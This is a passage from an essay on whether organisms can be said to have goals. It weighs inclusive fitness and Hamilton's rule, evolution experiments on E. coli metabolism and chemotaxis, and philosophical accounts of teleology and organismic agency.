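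Other wasps have even fewer sons than Hamilton's theory predicts. Iritani, West and Abe (2021) showed mathematically in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* that cooperation between related females could be the reason. This lets us keep inclusive fitness as the wasps' goal only if someone can show, without using the sex ratios, that females of those species cooperate. Some wasps may also not be at the optimum. Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues (2020) found in *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* that genetic differences between 25 laboratory lines accounted for about 11% of the variation in sex ratio. We would not expect such differences if selection had fixed a single best strategy.

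The sex-ratio formula therefore predicts the direction and rough size correctly in many species, and it could have got either wrong. This is good evidence for the goal, but it does not justify claiming that wasps maximise inclusive fitness exactly.

### When "fittest" means "what survived"

An old objection to natural selection is that "the survival of the fittest" is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that left the most descendants, then the fittest leave the most descendants whatever happens. A goal defined this way would be as trivial as the track goal, because we could say that every organism aimed to leave exactly as many descendants as it did, and none would ever fail. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, similarly call it a truism that a trait evolved by selection because the genes behind it left more copies than their alternatives.

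The standard reply is that fitness is a propensity, a tendency to leave offspring in a given environment, and not the number an organism actually leaves. If two genetically identical bacteria are swimming side by side and a pipette sucks one up and kills it, the survivor may leave a million descendants and the other none, but they were equally fit. Likewise, a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads even if it lands heads seven times out of ten. On this view, fitness is usually defined as the expected number of offspring, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring, but the statement that they did can be false.

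The reply works only if we can estimate the propensity without counting the descendants whose number we want to explain. In the sex-ratio example, we can calculate the scores of 150 and 133 from the arithmetic of mating before any wasp lays an egg. We can also measure how well two types reproduce in one batch and use the result to predict how well they will reproduce in another.

A type with more expected offspring per year can still grow more slowly in the long run. Suppose each member of one type leaves 2 offspring every year, while each member of another leaves 4 in a wet year and, on average, half an offspring in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, the second type has the higher average, 2.25. But over one wet and one dry year, the first type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by only 4 × ½ = 2. For long-run evolution, Lehmann and Rousset therefore use the geometric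 growth rate of a rare mutant's lineage, which multiplies growth across generations instead of averaging offspring within one. "Fitness" can thus refer to more than one candidate goal, and a biologist has to choose between them before seeing which type wins.

### Costs and benefits found afterwards

A similar dispute concerns Hamilton's rule. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson claimed in *Nature* that the rule "almost never holds". The next year, 137 researchers signed a rebuttal, and other defenders of the rule replied that it needs no restrictive assumptions. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, argue that the defenders could claim this only because they had begun to calculate the rule's costs and benefits from the outcome.

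The method they criticise starts with three lists: which individuals carry a gene, who interacted with whom, and how many offspring each individual had. It then fits the equation

w = W₀ − Cg + Bg′ + e

to the lists. Here g is 1 for a carrier and 0 for a non-carrier, g′ is the average for its partners, and e is the error. The researcher picks the baseline W₀, the cost C and the benefit B that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Relatedness, R, is cov(g′, g) ÷ var(g), where var(g) measures how much individuals differ in carrying the gene. Errors from this kind of fit are never correlated with g, so

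cov(w, g) = (RB − C) × var(g).

By the Price equation, the left side is positive exactly when the gene becomes more common, so RB is greater than C whenever that happens and less than C whenever the gene becomes rarer. The rule therefore always holds, but anyone who has the three lists already knows whether the gene became more common or rarer.

In a worked example by Allen and colleagues, B is 19/11, C is 3/11 and R is 7/15, so RB (about 0.81) is well above C (about 0.27). The gene could have spread by chance, and the data contain nothing about helping, even though the usual interpretation is that the gene spread because it makes its carriers help their relatives at a cost to themselves.

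The method can misclassify both harmful and helpful behaviour. Allen and colleagues imagine a "jealous" individual that seeks out and attacks a very successful neighbour, lowering the neighbour's offspring from 5 to 4 and its own from 1 to 0. The victim still does better than average, so having a jealous partner is associated with high fitness, and the method classifies the attack as costly cooperation. They also imagine a "nurse" that gives up half an offspring, on average, to raise a struggling neighbour's expected number from 0 to ½. The neighbour still does badly, so the method classifies the nursing as spite.

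Birch and Okasha show that the two sides were mostly talking about different versions of the rule. In what they call the special version, b and c are fixed payoffs in a particular model, such as two offspring gained and one lost. This version is exact if the payoffs add together, but often fails if the benefit of help depends on whether the recipient also helps. Nowak and his co-authors meant this version. In the general version, b and c come from the fit just described, and the rule is true of every population. Its defenders meant this version, so each side was right about the version it meant.

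Biologists who study kin selection mostly use a third, approximate version, in which b and c are the rates at which fitness changes as behaviour changes slightly. It requires selection to be weak and the effects of genes to add up, but payoffs need not add up.

Biologists can use the special and approximate versions to make predictions, because they can estimate the payoffs or rates first and then see whether the behaviour spreads. The general version tests nothing when its numbers come from the change it is supposed to explain. If they come from a model instead, any predictions rest on the model's assumptions. Applying the numbers to new conditions is also risky. Birch and Okasha point out that in some simple models, raising relatedness also changes b and c, which makes cooperation less likely to evolve.

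Allen and colleagues conclude that the general version explains nothing either. Birch and Okasha disagree, because a principle can help to explain things without predicting them, for example by showing what very different models have in common. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a way to organise theories. But the rule does not provide evidence that an organism has inclusive fitness as its goal, because it holds for every gene that spreads, including genes that harm the organism carrying them.

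### Which quantity is maximised

Okasha and Martens asked what organisms would appear to maximise when payoffs are not additive. They imagined two rational players with a given utility function and looked for the Nash equilibria of their game, which are the pairs of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. They then checked whether these equilibria matched the outcomes of evolution. If the two match for some utility function, organisms evolve to behave as if they were maximising that function.

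When payoffs add up, inclusive fitness passes this test. Both players help if rb > c, and neither does if rb < c, as in evolution. Another utility function, which Grafen proposed in 1979, also passes. It is r times what the actor would get if its partner made the same choice, plus (1 − r) times what the actor gets given the partner's actual choice. This amounts to assuming that the partner will copy the actor with probability r.

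The two differ when payoffs are not additive. Suppose that an organism that helps has 5 fewer offspring and its partner has 8 more, but that if both help, each has a bonus of 4 more. All payoffs are relative to a baseline of ten offspring, and r is ½. Okasha and Martens take inclusive fitness here to be the actor's own payoff plus r times its partner's, because it is unclear which of the two should get credit for the bonus.

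| Choices | Actor's own payoff | Inclusive fitness | 1979 quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 7 | 10.5 | 7 |
| Only the actor helps | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| Only the partner helps | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two players who maximise inclusive fitness could both keep refusing to help, because the first to help would lower its inclusive fitness from 0 to −1. In evolution, however, helping spreads until everyone does it. Even when helpers are rare, a helper meets another helper half the time, so its average payoff is ½ × 7 + ½ × (−5) = 1, while almost all non-helpers get 0. The 1979 quantity gives the right answer, because by that measure helping is better whatever the partner does. Okasha and Martens prove that this quantity works for every game of this kind, but leave open whether it works in more complicated models.

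The costs and benefits in the general version of Hamilton's rule can change with gene frequencies even when the interaction itself does not. In this example, the cost falls from about 3.7 when helpers are rare to about 2.3 when nearly everyone helps. Okasha and Martens reject using these costs and benefits to save inclusive fitness as the organism's goal, because a goal that changes with gene frequencies would be trivial. For the same reason, they require r to stay constant as the population evolves.

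Fromhage and Jennions propose keeping inclusive fitness but redefining it. They imagine a reference gene that is present in the organism, rare in the population, inherited fairly and almost never active. They score the organism by the number of extra copies of this gene that exist because of it. An organism that has four offspring and enables its full sister to have two more scores 4 + ½ × 2 = 5, and in an outbreeding diploid species the expected number of copies is half of that. They subtract nothing for help the organism received. Fromhage and Jennions call this the "folk" definition because textbooks often use it, although theorists consider it a mistake.

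They argue that Hamilton's subtraction causes a problem in species whose breeders depend on helpers. If a pair cannot raise any young alone, all its offspring are due to help, so the breeders get no credit for them after the subtraction. Being a helper would then seem better than being a breeder, which is absurd if breeders pass on more genes.

The reference gene is meant to represent the common interest of an organism's genes. Some genes spread at the expense of the rest, for example by getting into more than half of the organism's offspring while reducing how many it has. Any unlinked gene that suppresses one of these genes will then tend to spread. Fromhage and Jennions expect the interest shared by most genes to prevail in the long run, so that bodies end up well designed for passing on a typical gene.

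Fromhage and Jennions's proposal can differ from Okasha and Martens's model on where evolution ends. Suppose that helping costs 5 and gives the partner 12, but that when both partners help, they interfere with each other and each lose 4. With r still ½, carriers of a rare gene that makes them always help get an average payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−5) = −1, so the gene dies out. If a gene makes its carriers help only occasionally, two carriers almost never help at the same time. Each act of helping then costs 5 and gives other carriers an average of ½ × 12 = 6, so the gene spreads. Okasha and Martens assume that behaviour is fixed by type, which excludes the second gene. Fromhage and Jennions assume that such mutations will eventually occur, and in their simulations organisms came closer to maximising folk inclusive fitness as the genetic system became more flexible.

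On Fromhage and Jennions' account, maximising the folk quantity is necessary but not sufficient for a stable outcome. In the earlier example with the bonus, a population without helpers maximises this quantity, since a single individual that switched to helping would lower its score by 1. Yet a gene that makes relatives help each other can still invade, as they accept for such cases.

When payoffs are additive, Hamilton's definition, the folk definition and the 1979 quantity all favour the same behaviour, so it does not matter which one a biologist tests. Otherwise, "maximising inclusive fitness" can mean several things, and a biologist who picks the definition that fits after watching the animals has to include the rejected definitions in N, the number of candidate goals.

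## What experiments on bacteria show

For bacteria that grow in a flask without helping or harming each other, the choice between definitions of fitness hardly matters. If an experimenter keeps moving some of the cells to fresh medium before the food runs out, the type that divides fastest takes over, so cells leave more copies of their genes by growing faster. The experimenter can calculate the best way to grow under given conditions, then observe whether the cells evolve to grow that way over hundreds of generations.

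### How much protein to make

*E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but needs special proteins to take it up and digest it. Making these proteins slows the cell's growth, which is a waste if there is little lactose. Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, calculated how much of these proteins the cell should make. To find how much production slows growth, they grew cells without lactose but with IPTG, a chemical that switches on production and that the cell cannot digest. At full production, the cells grew about 4.5% more slowly. To find how much the proteins help, they added different amounts of lactose and measured growth.

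Let Z be the amount of protein, with Z = 1 for an ordinary cell at full production, and let L be the concentration of lactose in millimoles per litre. As fractions of the growth rate, the curves that Dekel and Alon fitted were approximately

cost = 0.02Z ÷ (1 − Z/1.8)

benefit = 0.17Z × L ÷ (L + 0.4).

The benefit rises in proportion to Z, but the cost rises more and more steeply, so each concentration of lactose has a best value of Z. At 0.6 millimoles per litre, the best value is about 1, which is the amount an ordinary cell makes. At 0.1 it is about 0.42, and at 5 it is about 1.16. Below about 0.05, the best value is zero.

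Dekel and Alon then let *E. coli* evolve at several concentrations of lactose. They always added IPTG, so that the lactose itself did not affect production. Within a few hundred generations, production had moved to about the predicted levels.

The prediction was based only on measurements of cells that had not yet evolved, so nobody used the outcome to choose the target. It also required production to fall where lactose was scarce and rise where it was plentiful, so a general drift in one direction would have contradicted it in some of the tubes.

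A later experiment supports this result without relying on fitted curves. *E. coli* normally uses lactose both as food and as the signal to make the proteins. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* (2011) describes how researchers separated the two roles by using a signal that the cells could not digest and a food that did not act as a signal. They could then determine the best level of production directly from growth rates. In constant conditions, the cells again evolved to the predicted level. When conditions alternated between a high and a low need for the proteins, the cells changed their production overall instead of adjusting it separately to each condition. Separate adjustment would have given only a limited advantage, so selection for it was weak.

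### A better way to live on glycerol

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, made a prediction about the metabolism of the whole cell. They used flux balance analysis, which starts from a list of the chemical reactions that the cell can carry out. Each reaction has a flux, the rate at which it turns some chemicals into others. In steady growth, the cell has to use up each internal chemical as fast as it makes it. If v is the list of fluxes, and the matrix S records how much of each chemical each reaction makes or uses, this means that

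Sv = 0.

Many lists of fluxes satisfy this equation without exceeding the limits on how much food and oxygen the cell can take in. A computer searches them for one that gives the most growth.

Ibarra and colleagues used a model to calculate the highest possible growth rate for every combination of food intake and oxygen intake. They did not adjust the model to fit their measurements. On a graph of food intake against oxygen intake, they drew a line of optimality, along which the cell has the right amount of oxygen to get the most growth from its food. On one side of the line, the cell wastes resources in cycles of reactions that achieve nothing, and on the other it releases part of its food as acetate.

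The cells were on the predicted line from the start when they grew on malate, an organic acid, but far from it when they grew on glycerol. Ibarra and colleagues suggested that this strain had presumably never had to compete with glycerol as its only source of carbon. It is easy to explain away a failed prediction like this, but their explanation led to a new prediction that the cells would evolve towards the line if they had to live on glycerol for long enough.

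The researchers kept two cultures on glycerol at 30°C for 40 days, or about 700 generations. In one, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which cut the doubling time from about three hours to an hour and a quarter. The two cultures took somewhat different routes to nearly the same point on the line. A third culture, which started from a different point and grew at 37°C, also reached the line. Another 300 generations brought no further change in the first two cultures, and their cells stayed close to the line when the researchers varied the growth conditions. Ibarra and colleagues remark that the model cannot predict the path evolution takes, only where it ends, which is what the predictability condition requires.

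The line of optimality shows how food, oxygen and growth should go together but not how much food the cell should take in, so a cell can be on the line without growing as fast as possible. On malate, the growth rate rose by about a fifth over 500 generations because the cells took in more malate and oxygen, which moved them along the line. The model did not predict that rise. On glucose, growth also became faster, but the cells released acetate and got less growth from each gram of sugar than cells on the line would have, so the goal of growing fast describes them better than the goal of avoiding waste. Fong, Marciniak and Palsson (2003), in *Description and Interpretation of Adaptive Evolution of Escherichia coli K-12 MG1655*, found that strains grown on other foods also evolved towards the highest growth rate, which did not always go with the highest yield.

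Deleting a gene is another way to give a population a problem that its ancestors did not have. According to *Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (2004), strains missing one metabolic gene increased their growth rates by 87% on average as they evolved. A model correctly predicted the final growth rate for 39 of the 50 strains tested but not for the other 11, which shows that the prediction could fail.

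### Eleven candidate objectives

In flux balance analysis, researchers usually assume that growth is the cell's objective. Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, compared growth with ten alternatives. The alternatives included using the fewest reactions and making the most ATP from each unit of glucose (ATP supplies energy for much of the cell's work). They tried each objective alone and with various extra constraints, and used each of the 99 resulting combinations to predict how the cell divides its chemicals between pathways at ten branching points. They compared these predictions with fluxes that researchers had measured in six conditions by feeding the cells glucose labelled with carbon-13.

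No objective predicted best in every condition. In flasks with plenty of glucose and either oxygen or nitrate, the best predictions came from assuming that cells make the most ATP per unit of flux. A cell with this objective makes ATP while keeping its reactions slow overall, so it needs less enzyme. In chemostats, vessels into which researchers steadily feed medium so that one scarce nutrient limits growth, the best predictions came from assuming that cells make the most ATP or the most new cell material from each unit of glucose. ATP per unit of flux was almost useless there without extra constraints.

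When glucose and oxygen were plentiful, the bacteria turned 58% of their acetyl-CoA, a compound at one of the main branching points of metabolism, into acetate and released it. When glucose was scarce, they released no acetate. Releasing partly used food may be worthwhile if there is plenty more and the enzymes needed to use it fully take a lot of resources to make.

In flasks without oxygen or nitrate, all five of the objectives that Schuetz and colleagues examined in detail predicted the fluxes well. This is weak evidence for any of the objectives, because the cell has few options in these conditions and some of the measurements were imprecise.

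The objectives mostly came from earlier work, so researchers could state them without using these measurements. But picking the best objective did use the measurements, and we have to correct for that. The correction for choosing one of 11 objectives is log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. Choosing separately for each of the six conditions would raise it to about 21 bits. Choosing one objective for plenty and one for scarcity takes about 7 bits, plus something for deciding to group the conditions this way after seeing the results. Applying the same two objectives to new conditions requires no further correction.

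Choosing the extra constraints gives researchers even more freedom to make a goal fit. For example, Schuetz and colleagues could make maximum growth per unit of glucose fit the flasks with oxygen, but in one version this required capping the cell's oxygen intake at between 5 and 7 millimoles per gram of cells per hour. The measured limits are more than 11, so a fit that depends on this cap gives the goal little support.

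In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) used three competing objectives instead of looking for a single best one. They found that the metabolism of nine bacteria was close to the Pareto surface, the set of states in which a cell cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Many different states lie on this surface, so it is a broader target than a single optimum. They propose that evolution trades off doing well in present conditions against needing little adjustment when conditions change. If so, we should not expect a bacterium from a changeable environment to be exactly optimal under any one set of laboratory conditions.

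### Inferring the objective from the fluxes

Other researchers work backwards from the measured fluxes to the objective, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The method in *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* searches for a weighted sum of fluxes that the cell could be maximising. Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, go further and use a computer to construct an objective that is not on any existing list.

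Suppose a cell can take in up to 10 units of sugar, which it can burn for energy or use to build new material. If it burns 4 and builds with 6, the observation fits an objective that gives both uses equal weight. If it builds with all 10, any objective that gives building at least as much weight as burning fits. If it burns 3, builds with 5 and leaves 2 unused, the only weighted sum that fits exactly gives both uses zero weight.

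Inferring weights is therefore more informative than copying a goal from the cell's movements, because the data can rule out every interesting set of weights. But infinitely many sets can also fit the data, as they do for the cell that uses all its sugar for building. *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by describing the whole range of objectives that fit the measured fluxes instead of just one.

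This is a reasonable way to find a candidate goal, but a researcher who counts the same fluxes as evidence for the goal, instead of using the weights to predict new fluxes, is attributing the goal retrospectively.

Comparing weights from different conditions is a partial test. The weighted-sum method gave very similar weights for *E. coli* with and without oxygen, although the fluxes were quite different, and growth had by far the largest weight in both. The second set of fluxes could have led to different weights, so the match is some evidence that growth matters in both conditions. But the findings of Schuetz and colleagues suggest that weights inferred from cells with plenty of glucose may predict poorly when glucose is scarce.

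### Swimming towards useless food

Growth is also a poor predictor of where *E. coli* swims. In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria find food by sensing the energy they get from it. If so, they should approach any good source of energy and ignore anything they cannot use. Julius Adler tested this in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (*Science*, 1969), several pages of which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*.

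Adler put the open end of a tube 0.2 millimetres wide, filled with a solution of the chemical being tested, into a suspension of bacteria. After an hour he took the tube out, spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies that grew. At the most attractive concentration, about 187,000 cells swam into a tube of glucose. No more cells entered a tube of gluconate than entered a tube without an attractant, although cells divided about as fast on gluconate as on glucose. Serine attracted about 194,000 cells. Pyruvate, which the bacteria make from serine and readily use, attracted none.

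He also tested mutants that could not use galactose, a sugar that normally attracts *E. coli*. One strain had a mutation in each of the three genes for the enzymes that process galactose, and another had lost all three genes. Both swam towards galactose in large numbers. Other mutants used a chemical normally but failed to approach it. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, using receptors separate from the enzymes that digest them.

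The mutants' swimming fits the chemical goal better than the gene goal. We could defend the gene goal by pointing out that the mutants inherited their receptors from cells that could live on galactose, but this changes the goal to doing what usually helped the cell's ancestors. The new goal needs its own test, such as letting the mutants evolve for hundreds of generations where following galactose leads them away from food. If the defence is right, they should stop following galactose.

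### Cells that die for others

Survival is a simpler candidate goal than leaving copies of one's genes, but some bacteria regularly behave in ways that kill them. Certain strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill other strains of the same species. A cell typically bursts and dies when it releases its colicin. Neighbours of its own strain are immune and may gain food and space when their competitors die.

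Khan's *The limits of our explanation* describes how cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a structure called a fruiting body. About one cell in ten becomes a spore that can withstand heat and drying. Three in ten remain rod-shaped and look for prey, and six in ten die, providing nutrients that help other cells turn into spores.

Inclusive fitness can explain such deaths if they help close relatives enough. Suppose a cell would leave 0.1 descendants on average if it did not burst, and bursting allows its neighbours to leave 0.3 more. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for bursting spreads if the cell's relatedness to those neighbours is more than a third. If the cell is certain to die soon anyway, it loses no descendants by bursting, so any benefit to relatives is enough.

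These numbers are invented, and the danger with explanations of this kind is that someone who has not measured the benefit or the relatedness can always suppose they are large enough. Birch's *The philosophy of social evolution* lists possible explanations for a model in which altruism seems to evolve without help going to relatives. Carriers of the gene may be meeting each other more often than it appears, the behaviour may not leave the helper worse off in the long run, or something other than natural selection may be responsible. Researchers can check each of these possibilities, but anyone who picks one without checking is changing the explanation after the fact to keep the goal.

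A better test sets the relatedness first and then observes the result. Khan cites an experiment by Diggle and colleagues on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cells use chemical signals to coordinate group behaviour. Some mutants lack a working signalling system and can benefit from the efforts of cells that have one. When the researchers kept the two types apart, so that cells interacted mainly with their own kind, the cells with working signals did better relative to the mutants. Inclusive fitness predicts this result, and the experiment could have gone the other way. The result supports inclusive fitness as an explanation of cooperation between bacteria, but not of cell death, since none of the cells had to die to cooperate.

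The evidence for *M. xanthus* is less direct. Its cells repair each other by exchanging parts of their outer membranes, but only with cells that have the same version of a surface protein called TraA. If two cells have matching TraA but are not siblings, the exchange can deliver a poison. This suggests that help goes mainly to relatives, but we can't tell from it how much a dying cell gives up or how much the spores gain. Khan argues that explanations based on kinship remain inconclusive without more detail about the mechanism. She also points out that nobody has adequately explained how these bacteria keep hunting in groups when some cells could cheat.

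Measuring relatedness is also harder in bacteria than in wasps, because bacteria can pass genes directly to their neighbours. Birch counts this as a further source of relatedness. Two cells may share a gene for helping that one has just received from the other, even if most of their other genes are only distantly related. A researcher therefore has to decide which genes to count before measuring relatedness. If they choose the genes that make the sacrifice look worthwhile, they have chosen the goal after the fact.

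### Familiar and unfamiliar surroundings

The prediction for glycerol was wrong on the first day and nearly right on the fortieth, although the food and the model were the same. The bacteria had changed because selection had acted on them in that flask for 700 generations. Adler's mutants had not evolved over many generations with galactose they couldn't use. The *E. coli* that failed to avoid antibiotics in Li and colleagues' experiment probably had little history of antibiotic gradients either. Fast growth, or more copies of the cell's genes, seems to be a good prediction where selection has had time to work, but the proximate target is often a better guide in new surroundings.

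But a biologist could also excuse any failure by saying that the surroundings were new. To use this explanation fairly, the biologist needs evidence about the population's past that does not come from the behaviour being explained. In an evolution experiment, researchers have a full record of what the cells have lived on. They often have to guess at a strain's earlier history, as Ibarra and colleagues did about glycerol, and such a guess provides little support until somebody tests its consequences.

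Even when a food is familiar, a growth goal may not predict every behaviour. Before any evolution in the laboratory, *E. coli* used malate and succinate about as efficiently as the model allowed. Yet in Adler's test malate attracted only about 5,000 cells and succinate about 8,000, a small fraction of the number that glucose attracted. Perhaps these chemicals seldom form gradients worth following where *E. coli* lives, but someone would have to measure that. Until then, a growth goal's success in predicting how the cell uses malate gives little reason to expect it to predict where the cell swims.

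## Whether being selected for a consequence makes it the system's goal

*E. coli* has receptors for aspartate because cells with them left more descendants than cells without them. It doesn't follow that a swimming cell has the goal of leaving descendants. The receptors would work the same way if aspartate had recently become poisonous. Many biologists and philosophers therefore hold that reproduction explains why an organism is built as it is, but that the organism does not pursue reproduction.

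### From ancestors to appetites

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection favours an inherited trait because of what the trait did for reproduction in earlier generations.
2. The organism contains only the resulting mechanisms, such as receptors, motors and appetites.
3. These mechanisms respond to present conditions in the same way whether or not the response still helps the organism to reproduce.
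4. Fitness therefore explains the organism's design, but the organism does not pursue fitness.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that we should think of organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Their reason, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and fit its behaviour to what the situation requires. Selection can only make an inherited response more or less common afterwards.

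Yudkowsky took their phrase as the title of an essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), whose main example is the human taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and had more surviving children. Many people now get more calories than is good for them but still prefer ice cream. If taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

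Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. Its designer intended it to turn cross-head screws, but it won't change shape when someone holds it against a screw with a single slot. The intention was in the designer's mind and is not a property of the metal. A taste bud has no designer. It exists because a long series of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children, but today it may lead someone to eat too much chocolate and have fewer children.

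When a system's surroundings stay the same, it is hard to tell whether the system is pursuing a result or repeating behavior that used to produce it. Arbital gives the example of a rat that has learned a maze. The rat makes the turns that led to food last time, and they will lead there again if the maze hasn't changed. An observer could find out more by moving the food. Birth control made a similar change for humans by separating sex from reproduction, which had made the desire for sex common.

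Selection did not give humans the single goal of maximising inclusive fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky accepts that a creature with that goal is possible in principle. It would need no appetite, because it would eat whenever it worked out that eating would help its genes. But animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason that far ahead, and a useful reward has to come soon after the behaviour. Fruit tastes sweet at once, while the child it helps make possible may arrive the following summer. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century, and when our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding.

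Few biologists would dispute the argument's claims about selection and inheritance. But its conclusion also depends on the assumption that a system pursues an outcome only if something in the system responds when the outcome is at risk. The test of recovery requires the same kind of response. *E. coli* passes this test for aspartate. If an experimenter removed half of a cell's close relatives from the dish, however, we would expect the cell to swim as before, and so to fail the test for gene copies, at least in its swimming.

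A population can improve without its individual members improving. When *E. coli* evolved to grow faster on glycerol, faster-growing mutants replaced the slower cells, which did not correct their own slow growth. So it may be reasonable to attribute the goal of fast growth to the evolving population, but not to any cell in it.

A chess program that searches ahead can be said to play to win, even though it only executes instructions, because it chooses its moves by their expected results. If we changed its rules so that stalemate counted as a win, it would start to aim for stalemates. The same reasoning doesn't show that an organism maximises fitness by executing its adaptations. Taste buds, for example, don't calculate the results of eating, so a change in those results doesn't change what they favour.

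### Behaviour that occurs because of its result

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account in the 1970s on which the organism can pursue fitness after all. According to Wright, a system does B for the sake of G if

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A rat that presses a lever for food meets both conditions if it presses because pressing has tended to produce food. *E. coli* makes longer runs uphill because doing so tended to take its ancestors to better places to grow. The rat's behaviour is explained by learning and the bacterium's by selection, but both behaviours exist because of what they tend to achieve. If this is all we mean by a goal, then explaining the cell's swimming by its effects on reproduction also gives us a reason to call reproduction its goal.

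Wright's account handles several of the difficult cases. A ball rolls down the side of a bowl because of gravity and the slope, not because rolling tends to take it to the bottom, so reaching the bottom is not its goal. The track goal also fails, since a cell does not make a series of movements because they tend to result in that same series.

Lowell Nissen, another philosopher, objected that the account does not fit even deliberate human action. For example, a pedestrian may press a disconnected button in order to change the traffic lights. Pressing the button has no tendency to change them, but the pedestrian presses it because they believe it does. This is a serious problem for Wright, who thought we describe other behaviour as goal-directed by metaphorical extension from human action. If human action doesn't have the structure he described, we can't extend that structure to other behaviour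 by metaphor. Nissen also doubted that the reference to a purpose disappears when we extend the description to other behaviour.

Impossible goals are a further difficulty. Someone may drink a potion in order to live for ever, although the potion has no tendency to make anyone immortal and nothing requires drinking it. Nissen argued that Wright could not account for such behaviour. He also thought that Wright had not ruled out backward causation, in which a future result causes the behaviour that leads to it.

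Wright can answer the last objection for bacteria by pointing to earlier results. A cell has its receptors because swimming led its ancestors to food, so the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause anything. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the condition that B tends to bring about G. When a mutant swims towards a sugar it cannot digest, its swimming does not tend to bring it food. We can still attribute the goal to the mutant if we read "tends" as "tended, among its ancestors". Defenders of the adaptation-executer view would then agree with every fact in Wright's description of the mutant, and disagree only about whether to call those past results its goal.

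### Organisms as agents

A biologist who rejects fitness as the organism's goal might still think that the organism has other goals. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether "this organism has a goal" describes a feature of the world, as "this organism has wings" does. They also ask whether biologists could replace explanations that mention goals with ones that don't, without losing anything.

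Biologists who follow Grafen usually say that goals are not real and that we could do without them. When they describe an animal as maximising its inclusive fitness, they are using shorthand for an explanation by selection. The philosopher Denis Walsh disagrees on both points. He regards purposes as real because an organism's behaviour depends on them in a wide range of conditions, much as an effect depends on its cause. Desmond and Huneman object by asking what we gain from adding purposes to our list of what exists if every such dependence counts as causal.

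Their own view, which takes something from each side, is that organisms do not have goals in the literal way that they have mass, but that any reasoner like us has to attribute goals to them in order to study them. They base this on Immanuel Kant, who imagined someone finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand. The laws of nature allow countless other figures and do not favour this one, so the finder assumes that the idea of a hexagon guided whoever drew it. Kant thought living things present a similar problem. A bird's hollow bones, wings and tail all suit it for flight, but the laws of mechanics would allow those parts to take a thousand other forms.

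The hexagon meets two conditions for a consequence specified in advance, since anyone can define a regular hexagon without looking at the sand, and one would be very unlikely to appear there by chance. For the bird, however, selection offers an explanation that Kant did not have in 1790, because it can produce an improbable arrangement without any guiding idea. Desmond and Huneman set out such an explanation for chemotaxis, in which cells with the mechanism reached more resources and outgrew the rest. They accept that this may be adequate for bacteria, but doubt that it works for all behaviour.

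Desmond and Huneman raise a doubt about organisms that do well in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose selection shaped an animal's responses for one environment, and in a very different one the animal responds in a new way that also suits it. If selection is the whole explanation, this looks like a lucky coincidence. A defender of selection can reply that the two environments are the same for the purposes of selection, because the same cues vary in both. Desmond and Huneman leave the question open. The reply works only if someone can say beforehand which differences between environments matter. Otherwise, any environment where the animal succeeds will count as one that selection prepared it for.

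*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* accepts that organisms direct their behaviour at goals, but denies that this is enough to make them agents. If selection has shaped a fixed rule linking each stimulus to a response, it has in effect determined in advance what the organism will do, and the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. The paper therefore looks for agency where an organism's inherited goals leave more than one course of action open and the individual has to settle on one. On this view, showing that a bacterium's goal is to reach aspartate would not show that the bacterium is an agent.

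Fulda (2013), in *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria are biological agents but not cognitive ones. He rejects the choice between treating them as machines and treating them as thinkers, and attributes both options to the assumption that goal-directed behaviour requires a system to represent its goals and the means to them. In his ecological account, a system is goal-directed if it reliably responds to its surroundings as a set of opportunities for attaining its goals. Agency is then a pattern in how an organism deals with its surroundings. It comes in degrees, and attributing it doesn't require finding a representation inside the cell. Bacteria aren't cognitive agents because only cognitive agents can act regardless of whether their goals are biological. A person who uses contraception would be a clear example.

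Fulda's account describes the swimming of *E. coli* well, since the cell responds to a gradient as something it can use. But we can't tell what counts as an opportunity until we know the goal. An attractant with no food value is an opportunity if the cell's goal is to get more of that chemical, but a trap if its goal is nourishment. We can use Fulda's account to say what it is to have a goal, but we need another way to find out which goal the cell has.

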